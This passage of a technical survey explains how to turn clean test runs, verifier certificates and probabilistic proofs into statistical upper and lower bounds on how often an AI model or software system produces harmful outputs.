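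*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much this can matter, using a model with two parameters: the overall probability x that a trial fails, and the probability r that the trial after a failure also fails. For small x, the chance of n clean trials in a row is about exp(−n(1 − r)x), so the upper bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If nine failures in ten are followed by another, three million clean turns rule out only risks above one in 100,000. We cannot estimate r from a clean test, because it contains no failures.

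The usual remedy is to draw whole conversations independently and count each as one trial. The bound then applies to the share of conversations that contain harm.

Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem. A tester could reach three million trials by writing 100 rewordings of each of 30,000 prompts. If the rewordings of a prompt always succeed or fail together, there are only 30,000 independent trials, enough to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. But repeats that turn up because a prompt is popular don't cause this problem, because those draws are still independent. Deleting them would distort D.

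### Deciding when to stop

The rule of three also holds only if the tester chose n in advance. Suppose a developer plans three million trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4.7 million, which is enough to support a bound of one in a million if there are no more failures. A model whose risk is exactly one in a million now has two chances to pass. It passes at the first check 5% of the time and at the second 2.6%, for a total of 7.6%. Allowing another extension after a second failure raises the total to 9.4%.

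*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two remedies and uses them to check whether a compiled neural network gives the same answers as the original. One is to divide the permitted error among checks planned in advance. With 2.5% for each of two checks, the developer in the example needs 3.7 million trials with no failures, or 5.6 million with one. The other is to use a bound that, like the gambler's, holds at every moment simultaneously, so the tester can look at the results at any time. In 840 checks against a threshold of one in a thousand, the paper's tool accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

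Repairing the model and testing again creates a less obvious version of this problem. If ten successive versions each have a risk just above one in a million, and each is tested on three million fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### Errors by the oracle

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) cites a standard result that 4,602 clean trials support a failure probability below one in a thousand with 99% confidence. It lists the assumptions behind this result, including that the oracle reports a failure if and only if one occurred. A good oracle might come close enough to that for a bound of one in a thousand, but small error rates dominate the result at one in a million.

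Suppose the true risk is one in a million and the oracle wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. A million trials then produce about 100 false alarms and one real harm. The one-sided upper limit for 101 flags is 119 in a million, over a hundred times the true risk, and more sampling can only lower it towards 101 in a million. The tester could subtract the false alarms, but would have to know their rate to within about 1%, and measuring it that precisely takes nearly 400 million replies already known to be harmless. Having people review every flagged reply is much easier, since a test of three million replies would produce only about 300 flags.

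Reviewing flagged replies does not find the harmful ones that the oracle missed. If the oracle detects a share s of harmful replies, a test of n replies that finds no harm bounds s·P, so the bound on P is 3/(s·n). The bound doubles if the oracle detects only half of harmful replies, and if it cannot detect a particular kind of harm, the test gives no bound on that kind. Measuring s requires harmful replies, which such a test does not provide. Testers can write or provoke some, but these may be easier to recognise than those the model produces in ordinary use.

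### The argument over ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers had met these limits by 1993, when Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

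They also examined two ways around this. The first was to extrapolate from how quickly debugging improves a program. In one experiment, fixing six bugs cut a program's failure probability from 0.98 to below 0.001 per input. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The second was redundancy. If three programs vote and each fails once in a million runs, two of them should fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, provided their errors are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than there would be if the errors were independent. A developer who multiplies a chatbot's risk by the miss rate of its safety filter also assumes independence, but a request disguised well enough to get past the chatbot may well get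 past the filter too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that evidence from testing, debugging records, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, fell short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. The options were to accept limited confidence, openly set a weaker requirement, or not deploy the system. Others have since credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but they rejected this in a later article, writing that what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence.

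Language models are easier to test than flight controls in one respect, because their target failure rate per input can be less strict. A flight controller that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so Butler and Finelli's target amounts to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A target of 10⁻⁶ per reply takes far fewer tests to check, and a developer can run many copies of a model in parallel. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, calculating that a system that receives one input a month, and can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, needs only 16 days of testing. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but thought that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then became the limiting factor.

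The same difficulty arises when the requirement is no failures over a period of use. The chance of any harmful reply in the next m queries is at most 5% only if P is below about 0.05/m. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 58m trials without a harmful reply, so covering one day of use takes about 58 days' worth of traffic.

### Can prior knowledge beat 3/n?

The rule of three does not use anything the tester knew before the test. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of P, and updates it with the results. Few experts could justify a complete prior, and when there are no failures the answer depends heavily on the prior's shape. Bishop and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference, in which the expert states only one or two facts about the prior and the tester takes the worst answer consistent with them.

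A proof can supply such a fact. Suppose it makes the tester believe, with probability θ, that the system has no faults and P is exactly 0. After n clean trials, the probability that P is no higher than a limit b is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to the worst case. A faultless system always gives a clean result. The worst case puts all the remaining probability just above b, since a smaller P would satisfy the claim and a larger P would be more likely to produce a failure in the test. These are the numbers of clean trials needed to be 95% sure that P is at most one in a million.

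| Prior probability of no faults, θ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million |
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their prior is the probability that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, rather than perfect. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With a prior of 90%, 69 million miles are enough, but with a prior of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million.

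So a prior of 90% usefully cuts the testing by a factor of four, but a limit of one in a billion still requires 750 million trials.

The gain is larger for a claim about future operation. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, ask how likely a system is to survive m further trials after n clean ones. If a faulty system fails each trial with probability q, the answer is

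[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ],

and they take the value of q that makes this smallest. With θ at 50%, a system that has run for a year without failure has at least an 83% chance of surviving another year of equal use. With θ at 90%, the figure is 97%. Under the rule of three alone, P could be as high as 3/n, and a system with that risk would survive the second year only 5% of the time.

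*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) suggests that this explains how aircraft certification works in practice. Flight tests cannot justify confidence in an aircraft type's entire lifetime, but together with a high θ they can justify confidence in six months of operation with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support another six months with a larger fleet.

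### What the prior has to carry

One objection is that the prior can determine most of the conclusion, and in the last row of the table it determines all of it. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% sure that a failure probability is below 0.0005. After 50 trials without a failure, the expert's worst-case probability of failure on the next trial is 0.00057. Without the prior, those 50 trials could rule out only risks above about 6%, so nearly all of the assurance comes from the expert's original belief.

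A high θ is also hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo would base it on the record of similar products that passed the same checks, but those products may have had faults that no one has found. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 article that no one collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

A more basic problem is that, for most kinds of harm, P is not exactly 0 in a language model that samples its replies. Salako and Zhao likewise say that self-driving software built on machine learning cannot be expected to be free of faults. The tester can replace 0 with a small positive value, as Zhao and colleagues do, but then no amount of testing without observed harm will support a claim that P is below that value. The proof must also cover everything the model will be asked, and none of the certificates in the previous section does. Zhao and colleagues place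 more hope in simple safety subsystems that avoid machine learning and can be verified by conventional means.

A prior that sounds pessimistic can still lead to overconfidence. Suppose a tester puts all their doubt on the possibility that the system fails every time. A single trial without failure would rule that out and leave the tester certain that the system is perfect. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a tester has to find it separately for each one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst priors for predicting failure-free operation, and these differ from the worst priors for bounding P.

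Salako and Zhao account for doubt about whether trials are independent. If the prior allows for dependent trials but not for a perfect system, a long run without failures eventually lowers confidence in the bound, because the better explanation becomes that the test cases were too easy or the oracle was missing failures. If the prior does allow for a perfect system, confidence levels off. With a 70% prior probability that the system is perfect and a 10% prior probability that trials are positively dependent, the worst-case confidence never rises above about 88%.

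## How do certificates on sampled inputs become a statement about all inputs?

Instead of sampling one reply to each input, a tester can run a verifier on each input and average the proved bounds. Suppose the verifier proves l(x) ≤ p(x) ≤ u(x) for every input x. Multiplying each term by D(x), the probability of receiving x, and adding up over all inputs gives

Σ D(x) · l(x) ≤ P ≤ Σ D(x) · u(x).

So P lies between the average lower bound and the average upper bound. This follows from arithmetic, without any statistics, and holds however loose the certificates are. The range of 2 to 12 in a million for the four-prompt assistant came from this kind of calculation, using exact risks for three prompts and bounds of 0 and 1 for the jailbreak.

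That calculation used the frequency of every prompt. Nobody knows these frequencies in real traffic, and no verifier is fast enough to cover every prompt. But both sums are averages over D, so a random sample can bound them. The tester fixes the oracle, the decoding setting and the verifier's budget, then draws n inputs independently from D and runs the verifier on each. The average of the l(x) minus a margin for sampling error is a lower limit on P, and the average of the u(x) plus a margin is an upper limit.

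Every sampled input has to stay in the average. If the verifier runs out of time on one, the tester enters the bounds the verifier has reached so far, or 0 and 1 if it has none. Replacing slow inputs with quicker ones would bias the result, because inputs that are hard to verify may be riskier than most.

### Averaging BEAVER's bounds

Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to prove that, for Qwen3-4B on the toxicity task, the probability of a non-toxic reply, averaged over 300 prompts, is between 0.684 and 0.908. The average risk on the sample is therefore between 9.2% and 31.6%. With 300 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 7.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, so P over the whole prompt distribution is at most 38.7%. The same calculation for all five models gives these limits, each with 95% confidence.

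| Model | Average risk on the sample | Lower limit on P | Upper limit on P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2% to 31.6% | 2.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.4% to 43.4% | 14.3% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.6% to 99.6% | 53.5% | none |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.3% to 96.9% | 61.2% | none |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.3% to 97.8% | 69.2% | none |

For the last three models, adding the margin takes the upper limit above 100%. The lower limits still show that these models produce toxic text in most replies to prompts of this kind.

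The range for Qwen3-4B is wide because the verifier left an average gap of 22 points between l(x) and u(x), and sampling added 7 points on each side. More computing per prompt narrows the gap, and more prompts reduce the sampling margin, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more computing per prompt and more prompts. The 300 prompts took about 168,000 forward passes. Wadhwa and colleagues also measured the gap at two other tolerances, so we can estimate what the same budget would have achieved at those tolerances.

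| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Prompts within the budget | Average gap | Sampling margin on each side | Total width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 | about 2,050 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 561 | 300 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 4,068 | 41 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.56 |

Here a rough certificate on many prompts is better than a precise one on few. Precision matters more as n grows, because the margin shrinks towards zero and the gap doesn't. If the average u(x) over D is the same as on the sample, using more prompts would never bring the upper limit for Qwen3-4B below 31.6%.

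One-sided certificates can be averaged too. Nazeri and colleagues' search proves only lower bounds, so u(x) is 1 for every prompt and the upper limit on P is always 100%. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran the search on 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, the proved lower bounds averaged 34%. Subtracting Hoeffding's margin for 50 prompts, which is 17 points, gives a lower limit on P of 17%.

### Counting verdicts

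A simpler method uses BEAVER's verdict on each prompt (risky, safe or undecided, at a threshold of 10%) instead of the bounds. A count of these verdicts then gives a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the share of D that is risky.

The limits we can put on the risky share depend on how the tester treats undecided prompts. If the tester counts them as not risky, the count is never too high, so the lower end of the interval is a valid lower limit on the risky share. If the tester counts them as risky, the count is never too low, so the upper end is a valid upper limit. Dropping undecided prompts gives no valid limit in either direction.

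Wadhwa and colleagues count undecided prompts as not risky. They define the distributional risk of a prompt distribution as the probability that BEAVER certifies a randomly drawn prompt as risky, and report an interval for it. The lower end of the interval is also a lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, however little computing BEAVER used. The upper end is not an upper bound on that share, as they note in an appendix, because it covers only the prompts that BEAVER certified. The table shows the difference for Qwen3-4B, with undecided prompts counted as risky in the last column.

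| Task | Risky / safe / undecided | Published 95% interval | Upper limit on the true risky share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email addresses | 153 / 147 / 0 | 45.2% to 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Insecure code | 103 / 54 / 143 | 29.0% to 40.0% | 86% |
| Toxicity | 54 / 142 / 104 | 13.8% to 22.8% | 58% |

Treating 40% as the upper limit on how much of this model's code could be wrong would be off by a factor of two. For email addresses, no prompts were undecided, so both ends of the interval are valid.

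Across the five models, the lower limits are at least 42% for email addresses and at least 27% for code. For toxicity, they range from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B. The five intervals for email addresses overlap, so Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that no model can be said to leak less than the others. Raising the confidence to 99% reduces the lower limits by only one or two percentage points. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish such figures with a model's weights, so that anyone adopting the model can rerun the test on the prompts they expect to receive.

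Counting verdicts gives a weak lower bound on P, however, because it ignores the size of each risk. For Gemma-3-12B on email addresses, the count implies only that P is at least 4.3%, while averaging the lower bounds from the same run gives at least 39%. The count instead measures how many prompts are dangerous enough for someone to exploit.

### Which population the number describes

In these experiments, D is a list of prompts that the researchers generated. For each task, they took 32 to 50 base requests, such as the opening of a sentence for the model to continue, and gave each one a persona, a short paragraph that presents the request as legitimate. They then made 100 to 200 variants of each persona by inserting extra instructions at random between its sentences. The lists contain 10,000 prompts for the email address task, 4,096 for the code task and 5,000 for the toxicity task.

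Sampling is hardly necessary for lists this short. With 32 prompts running at once, BEAVER finished one toxicity prompt every 4.2 seconds on average, so it could certify all 5,000 in about six hours. That would remove the sampling margin and leave only the gap between the bounds.

A claim about requests outside the list is much harder to support. The 300 toxicity prompts reuse only 50 base requests, which the researchers drew at random from the 1,196 in a benchmark. The prompts are therefore closer to 50 independent draws from the benchmark than to 300, and the margin for 50 draws is 17 percentage points. They provide no statistical evidence about what ordinary users ask.

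### Why n certificates cannot bound the risk below 3/n

Suppose a tester certifies n sampled inputs and every certificate is perfect, with u(x) = 0. A second assistant behaves identically except on a share s of D, where every reply is harmful, so its population risk is s. All n draws miss the harmful share with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, and in that case the tester also gets n perfect certificates for the second assistant.

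If s is slightly less than 3/n, that chance is above 5%. A method that reported an upper limit below s after n perfect certificates would be wrong about the second assistant more than 5% of the time, so its limit would not be a valid 95% bound. Without knowing more about the inputs outside the sample, no valid method can report a limit below about 3/n.

The rule of three applies here too, however strong each certificate is. Three hundred perfect certificates leave up to 1% of D unexamined, and in the worst case every reply to that 1% is harmful. Reducing that 1% to one in a million requires three million certified prompts, which would take nearly five months on one GPU at BEAVER's speed on the toxicity task.

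A single harmless reply to each of n prompts gives the same limit on P with less computing. A toxicity certificate took 538 forward passes on average, while a reply of up to 32 tokens takes at most 32. The computing used to certify n prompts could instead generate replies to about 17n prompts, and if all the replies were harmless, the limit would be about 17 times lower. Sampling replies is therefore better for a tester who wants only a guaranteed upper limit on a very small P, unless a proof also covers inputs outside the sample.

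### When knowing each prompt's risk helps

Certificates can still make an estimate of P more precise. How much they help depends on how the risk is distributed over prompts. One sampled reply to one sampled prompt is either harmful or harmless, so its variance is P(1 − P). This variance has two components:

P(1 − P) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x).

The average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) measures how much chance affects the reply to a given prompt, and the variance of p(x) measures how much prompts differ from one another. An exact certificate, with l(x) = u(x), gives p(x) and so eliminates the effect of chance in the reply. Only sampling more prompts can reduce the error from differences between prompts.

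When P is small, the proportion of the variance that remains after exact certification is roughly the average risk of the prompt behind a randomly chosen harmful output. In the four-prompt assistant, the jailbreak causes half of the harmful outputs and has a risk of 0.2, while the other prompts have almost no risk, so the average is about 0.1. Exact certificates would therefore cut the variance by a factor of about ten. If recipe requests replaced the jailbreak, the factor would be about 19,000. The table shows how many draws are needed for a standard error of 10% of P.

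| Assistant | P | Prompts needed with exact certificates | Prompts needed with one reply each |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the jailbreak | 4 in a million | 2.5 million | 25 million |
| Without the jailbreak | 2 in a million | 2,650 | 50 million |

Certificates are therefore most useful when many common prompts each carry a tiny risk, as the medicine question does. Sampling single replies almost never catches such harm, but a certificate measures the risk on any prompt that carries it. If a few prompts nearly always produce harm, they are hard to find, but one reply to each is usually enough to recognise them.

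A tester doesn't know in advance which case applies. A sample of 2,650 prompts has only a 2.6% chance of including the jailbreak. If the jailbreak isn't in the sample, the certificates would give a precise estimate of about 2 in a million, with no sign that it leaves out half of the risk. The guaranteed upper limit from that sample is at least 3/2,650, or about one in 900, which is hundreds of times larger than the estimate.

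BEAVER's results on email addresses resemble the concentrated case, though at a much higher level of risk. For Qwen3-4B, the average risk is at least 48.3%, and 147 of the 300 prompts are certified safe, meaning that each has a risk of at most 10%. The other 153 prompts must therefore leak an address at least 85% of the time on average. Differences between prompts then account for at least 56% of the variance, so knowing p(x) exactly for every prompt gives at most the precision of sampling one reply from each of 1.8 times as many prompts. This is still worthwhile here, because BEAVER needed about 16 forward passes per prompt, roughly the compute needed to generate one reply of the maximum length.

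The decomposition also affects how to design tests of reasoning models. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 prompts, which suits their purpose of checking whether answers follow from the reasoning. For estimating P, however, 500 prompts with one chain each would be better, because 10 prompts give little information about how prompts differ, however many chains the tester draws for each.

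### Region certificates for classifiers

A classifier gives one answer per input, so the averages can be computed by counting inputs. The share of sampled inputs with a region certificate, minus a sampling margin, is a lower limit on the share of inputs from D around which the answer is stable.

Region certificates also support a claim about inputs near those in D. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, define "tower robustness" as the probability that a classifier answers correctly at a random point in the ball around an input drawn from D. By the tower law, the rule for averaging averages, this equals the average over D of the fraction of each ball that the classifier gets right. That fraction is 1 for a ball with a certified correct answer and at least 0 for any other ball, so the share of sampled inputs that are certified and correct is an unbiased estimate of a lower bound on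 tower robustness. The bound applies to a blurred version of D, in which each input has been randomly disturbed.

Attacks give an upper limit on the stable share of the sample. An attack searches the ball for an input that changes the answer, and if it finds one, the ball is unstable. The stable share therefore can't exceed the share of sampled inputs on which the attack fails. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports this limit and the lower limit from certificates for one network on 10,000 test points, and they differ by only 1.72 percentage points. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 points is 1.2 points, so the undecided cases and the sampling error contribute about equally to the uncertainty.

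Some certificates come from a statistical test on each ball and are occasionally wrong, but these errors loosen the overall bound only slightly. If an unstable ball passes the test with probability at most α, it fails with probability at least 1 − α, so n passes in a row limit the unstable share to about 3/((1 − α)n). With α at 5%, that is only about 5% above 3/n. Mu and Lim's correction is more cautious than necessary. From an observed pass rate a, they infer that at least (a − α)/(1 + α) of the balls are truly stable, which at the same α is only about 90% even when every ball passes.

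Other methods average statistical scores for individual inputs. gRoMA, a tool that Levy and Perl describe, draws inputs from one output category, estimates each one's robustness score by sampling random disturbances, and averages the scores. *GREAT Score* (2023) averages a local score over images from a generative model. Its theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the average over about 3.2 million images is within 0.01 of the true value. The model can supply that many, but the guarantee applies to the images it produces, which may differ from those the classifier will receive.

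### Choosing the claim after seeing the data

So far the tester has fixed the claim in advance, such as a threshold of 10%. In practice a developer would rather look at the results and report the strongest claim they support. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, prove a theorem that allows this for classifiers. (An earlier workshop paper, *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models*, had already bounded robustness over a whole input distribution, either from samples alone or with the help of certificates for single inputs.)

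Their method reduces each sampled input to two numbers, the classifier's confidence and the robust radius. The confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer. The robust radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, and a local check has to supply it. A claim has the form "answers with a confidence of at least κ have a radius of at least ρ". Counterexamples are inputs with a confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ. On a chart with radius on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, they lie in the region that extends up and to the left from the point (ρ, κ).

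A sample is an ε-net if it contains at least one point from every such region that has a probability of ε or more. If the sample is an ε-net and a region contains no sampled points, the region must have a probability below ε. This is true of all the regions at once, so the tester can choose ρ and κ after looking at the chart. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

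s ≥ (2 / (ε · ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ) + d · ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))],

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the regions can separate points from one another. For these regions d is 2. The number of pixels, the number of classes and the size of the network don't appear in the formula because the theorem uses only the two numbers for each input. They do affect how long each local check takes.

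In their main experiments, Blohm and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁴ and allowed a 1% chance of error. They reserved half of that 1% for a separate estimate of how common high confidence is, which left δ = 0.005. The formula then gives 989,534 samples. Testing a single claim fixed in advance would take about 46,000 samples for the same ε and 99% confidence, so not fixing the claim in advance multiplies the number of samples by about 21. Most of the increase comes from the term d · ln(2s), which is about 29, while ln(1/δ) is only 5.3.

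A less ambitious plan, which fixes the confidence levels in advance, would need far fewer samples. For a single level, the tester can take ρ to be the smallest radius observed at or above that level, with no correction for choosing ρ after sampling. The chance that unseen inputs with an even smaller radius have a total probability of ε or more is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, because all n draws would have to miss them. Fixing 100 levels and giving each a hundredth of the permitted error would take about 92,000 samples. By the same reasoning, for a language model, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of D has an upper bound u(x) above the largest one in the sample.

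The theorem's final guarantee covers only confident answers, so it divides ε by p_min, the minimum share of inputs that must reach the confidence level. With p_min at 1%, the theorem guarantees that less than 1% of answers at that level fall short of the claimed radius. Even after nearly a million checks, this bound is still far above the failure rates that matter for a widely used model.

### How the theorem held up in tests

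Blohm and colleagues trained 40 image classifiers, with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters, and ran the method 230 times. In each run they derived a minimum radius for every confidence level, then checked these radii against 10,000 test images used neither for training nor for deriving the guarantee. In 211 runs the test images were consistent with the guarantee.

The 19 exceptions are more than the permitted 1% error would suggest, although the comparison is subject to chance. Five of the six exceptions for one small network came from the same split of the data, and another network had a similar cluster. Blohm and colleagues suspect the sampled images were unrepresentative. They had too few real images to draw a million independent ones, so they added random noise to the images they had.

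The results also differ by the type of local check. In 80 runs, the radius came from auto_LiRPA, a verifier that proves a lower bound on it, and two were inconsistent. The other 150 runs used an attack called PGD, which follows the network's gradients until the answer changes, and 17 were inconsistent. The networks and settings also differed, so this doesn't show that the attack caused the extra failures.

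A more basic problem is that the attack can overestimate the radius but not underestimate it, because it measures the distance to the changed answer it found, and a closer one may exist. A guarantee based on PGD therefore limits only how often PGD would succeed within the claimed radius, and a better attack might succeed far more often. The comparison with test images cannot detect this, because it used the same attack to measure their radii. Mu and Lim add that developers often train networks to resist a particular attack, so the networks that best withstand it may not be the most robust overall.

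Proof avoids this problem, but it only works on smaller networks and supports weaker claims. The largest network that Blohm and colleagues checked with auto_LiRPA had 1.7 million parameters, and each run took about four hours on a desktop computer. To make that feasible, they reduced the sample to 31,635 images, with ε at 0.0025 and p_min at 5%. The resulting guarantee allows up to 5% of confident answers to fall short.

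### "Certificates" that sample the replies

Several groups use the word "certificate" for a result that contains no proof about any individual input. Wadhwa and colleagues cite such work by Chaudhary and colleagues on bias and reading comprehension, and by Wang and colleagues on risks in multi-turn conversations. *Lumos* (2025), a later system by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, lets a developer describe a distribution of prompts and then computes a confidence interval from sampled replies. In one example, it generates multiple-choice questions from a medical database, each asking which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another.

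Such a certificate is an ordinary sampling bound. If each trial draws a fresh prompt and one reply, the certificate bounds P directly for the distribution the developer described. The examples in *Lumos* use 50 to 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. If all 1,000 answers were correct, a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the error rate. Another example uses a Bernstein bound with 50 samples. If all 50 answers were correct, the form of that bound given in the previous section would give an upper bound of only about 18%.

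Sampling one reply to each of many fresh prompts often estimates P better than averaging proved bounds. The 168,000 forward passes that BEAVER used for Qwen3-4B on toxicity would be enough to generate at least 5,200 such replies of up to 32 tokens each. Hoeffding's inequality would then place P within about 2 percentage points of the observed rate, whereas BEAVER's averaged bounds place it between 2% and 39%.

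Sampling one reply per prompt doesn't show how the risk is distributed across prompts. If half of all replies are harmful, every prompt might fail half the time, or half of the prompts might always fail. BEAVER's certificates can distinguish these cases, which call for different repairs. A tester could also distinguish them by sampling many replies to each prompt, but the verdict on each prompt would then have its own chance of error. Another drawback of sampling, Nazeri and colleagues note, is that a Clopper-Pearson interval can jump when the next harmful reply appears.

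## When does a proof reduce the number of samples needed?

Certificates for n sampled inputs cannot lower the upper limit on P below about 3/n, because they don't cover inputs outside the sample. A proof about a whole region of inputs can lower it further, provided the tester knows how much of the traffic falls in that region.

Divide the inputs into a region S, where a proof rules out harm, and the rest, U. Let D(U) be the probability that an input drawn from D falls in U, and let P_U be the average per-input risk of the inputs that do. Inputs in S add nothing to the risk, so

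P = D(U) · P_U.

Only P_U has to be estimated by sampling. Suppose D(U) is 10⁻³, so the proof covers 99.9% of traffic. If 300,000 inputs drawn from U produce no harm, then by the rule of three, P_U is below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, so P is below 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸. Sampling directly from D would require 300 million samples with no harm to establish the same bound.

| Share of traffic covered by the proof | D(U) | Clean samples needed to show that P is at most 10⁻⁸ |
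|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 300 million |
| 50% | 0.5 | 150 million |
| 90% | 0.1 | 30 million |
| 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 300,000 |
| 99.9999% | 10⁻⁶ | 300 |

A proof that covers half of the traffic only halves the sampling. The large savings come when almost nothing is left over.

The same idea works when the proof gives an exact risk instead of ruling out harm. In the four-prompt assistant, suppose a verifier finds the exact risks of the recipe, medicine and cleaning prompts, which together contribute 2 in a million to P. U then contains only the jailbreak, which has a probability of 10 in a million. Sampling a hundred replies to the jailbreak would estimate its risk of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.04, which gives the estimate of P a standard error of 0.4 in a million. Plain sampling would need 25 million queries to reach the same precision.

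If the proof only gives an upper limit u on the per-input risk throughout S, the equation becomes

P ≤ D(S) · u + D(U) · P_U.

Showing that P is at most 10⁻⁸ requires u to be well below 10⁻⁸. BEAVER's upper bounds rarely fall below a percent or two, which is far too high.

### Where the saving can disappear

The tester rarely knows D(U) exactly, but can bound it by drawing inputs from D and counting those that fall in U. This doesn't require running the model or consulting the oracle. If 1,000 of a million draws fall in U, D(U) is at most 1.064 × 10⁻³ with 97.5% confidence. That leaves a 2.5% chance of error for the bound on P_U, and the number of clean samples needed from U rises from 300,000 to about 390,000.

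Getting samples from U is harder. A tester who draws from D and discards everything in S needs 300 million draws to collect 300,000 inputs from U, as many as plain sampling would take. At a million queries a day, that is ten months of traffic. The model has to answer only the 300,000, but the tester has to check whether each draw is in S or U. If a check takes a hundredth as much work as running the model and judging its output, the test takes about a ninetieth of the work of plain sampling, but the proof saves nothing if a check takes as much work as running and judging.

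Drawing directly from U avoids discarding draws, but the inputs have to appear in the same proportions as in real use. Otherwise the tester must reweight them, as in importance sampling.

The proof also takes computation, which we can measure in runs of the model. Showing that P is at most b takes about 3/b clean runs without a proof and 3 · D(U)/b with one, so the proof is worthwhile only if it takes less computation than the runs it saves, about 3 · D(S)/b. For D(S) = 0.999, this limit is about 300 million runs when b = 10⁻⁸, but only about 3,000 when b = 10⁻³.

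Running a deterministic model on an input usually takes much less compute than verifying a region around that input. In *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) derive high-probability safety guarantees for any network from sampled inputs alone, as long as the input distribution is known or well modelled.

Certified balls around sampled inputs rarely help. Suppose a tester certifies a small ball around each of 10,000 logged photographs. The volume of the balls doesn't give their probability, since real photographs are not spread evenly over all possible pixel values. Without a mathematical model of D, the tester can only draw new photographs and count how many land in a ball. A new photograph almost never matches an old one closely at every pixel, so D(U) stays close to 1. Short prompts to a chat assistant do repeat exactly,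 so S could be a list of popular prompts, and checking whether an input is in S would be a simple lookup. Repeats become less likely once the input includes earlier turns and attached documents.

### Adding up the probability of boxes

Some methods choose regions whose probability they can calculate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses boxes, which limit each input variable to a range. The algorithm starts with one box containing every input. It repeatedly takes the boxes with the highest probability and uses bound propagation to try to prove that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it can prove neither, it splits the box in two.

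At any moment, P is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes, and at most that total plus the probability of the undecided ones. BEAVER computes its bounds in the same way, using partial replies instead of boxes. Using boxes requires a formula for the probability of any box, which exists for independent variables, mixtures of simple distributions, and Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another.

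Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that consists of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. The safety property requires that the network never give its highest score to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. With inputs spread evenly over these situations, the algorithm proved the following bounds on the probability of a violation.

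| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

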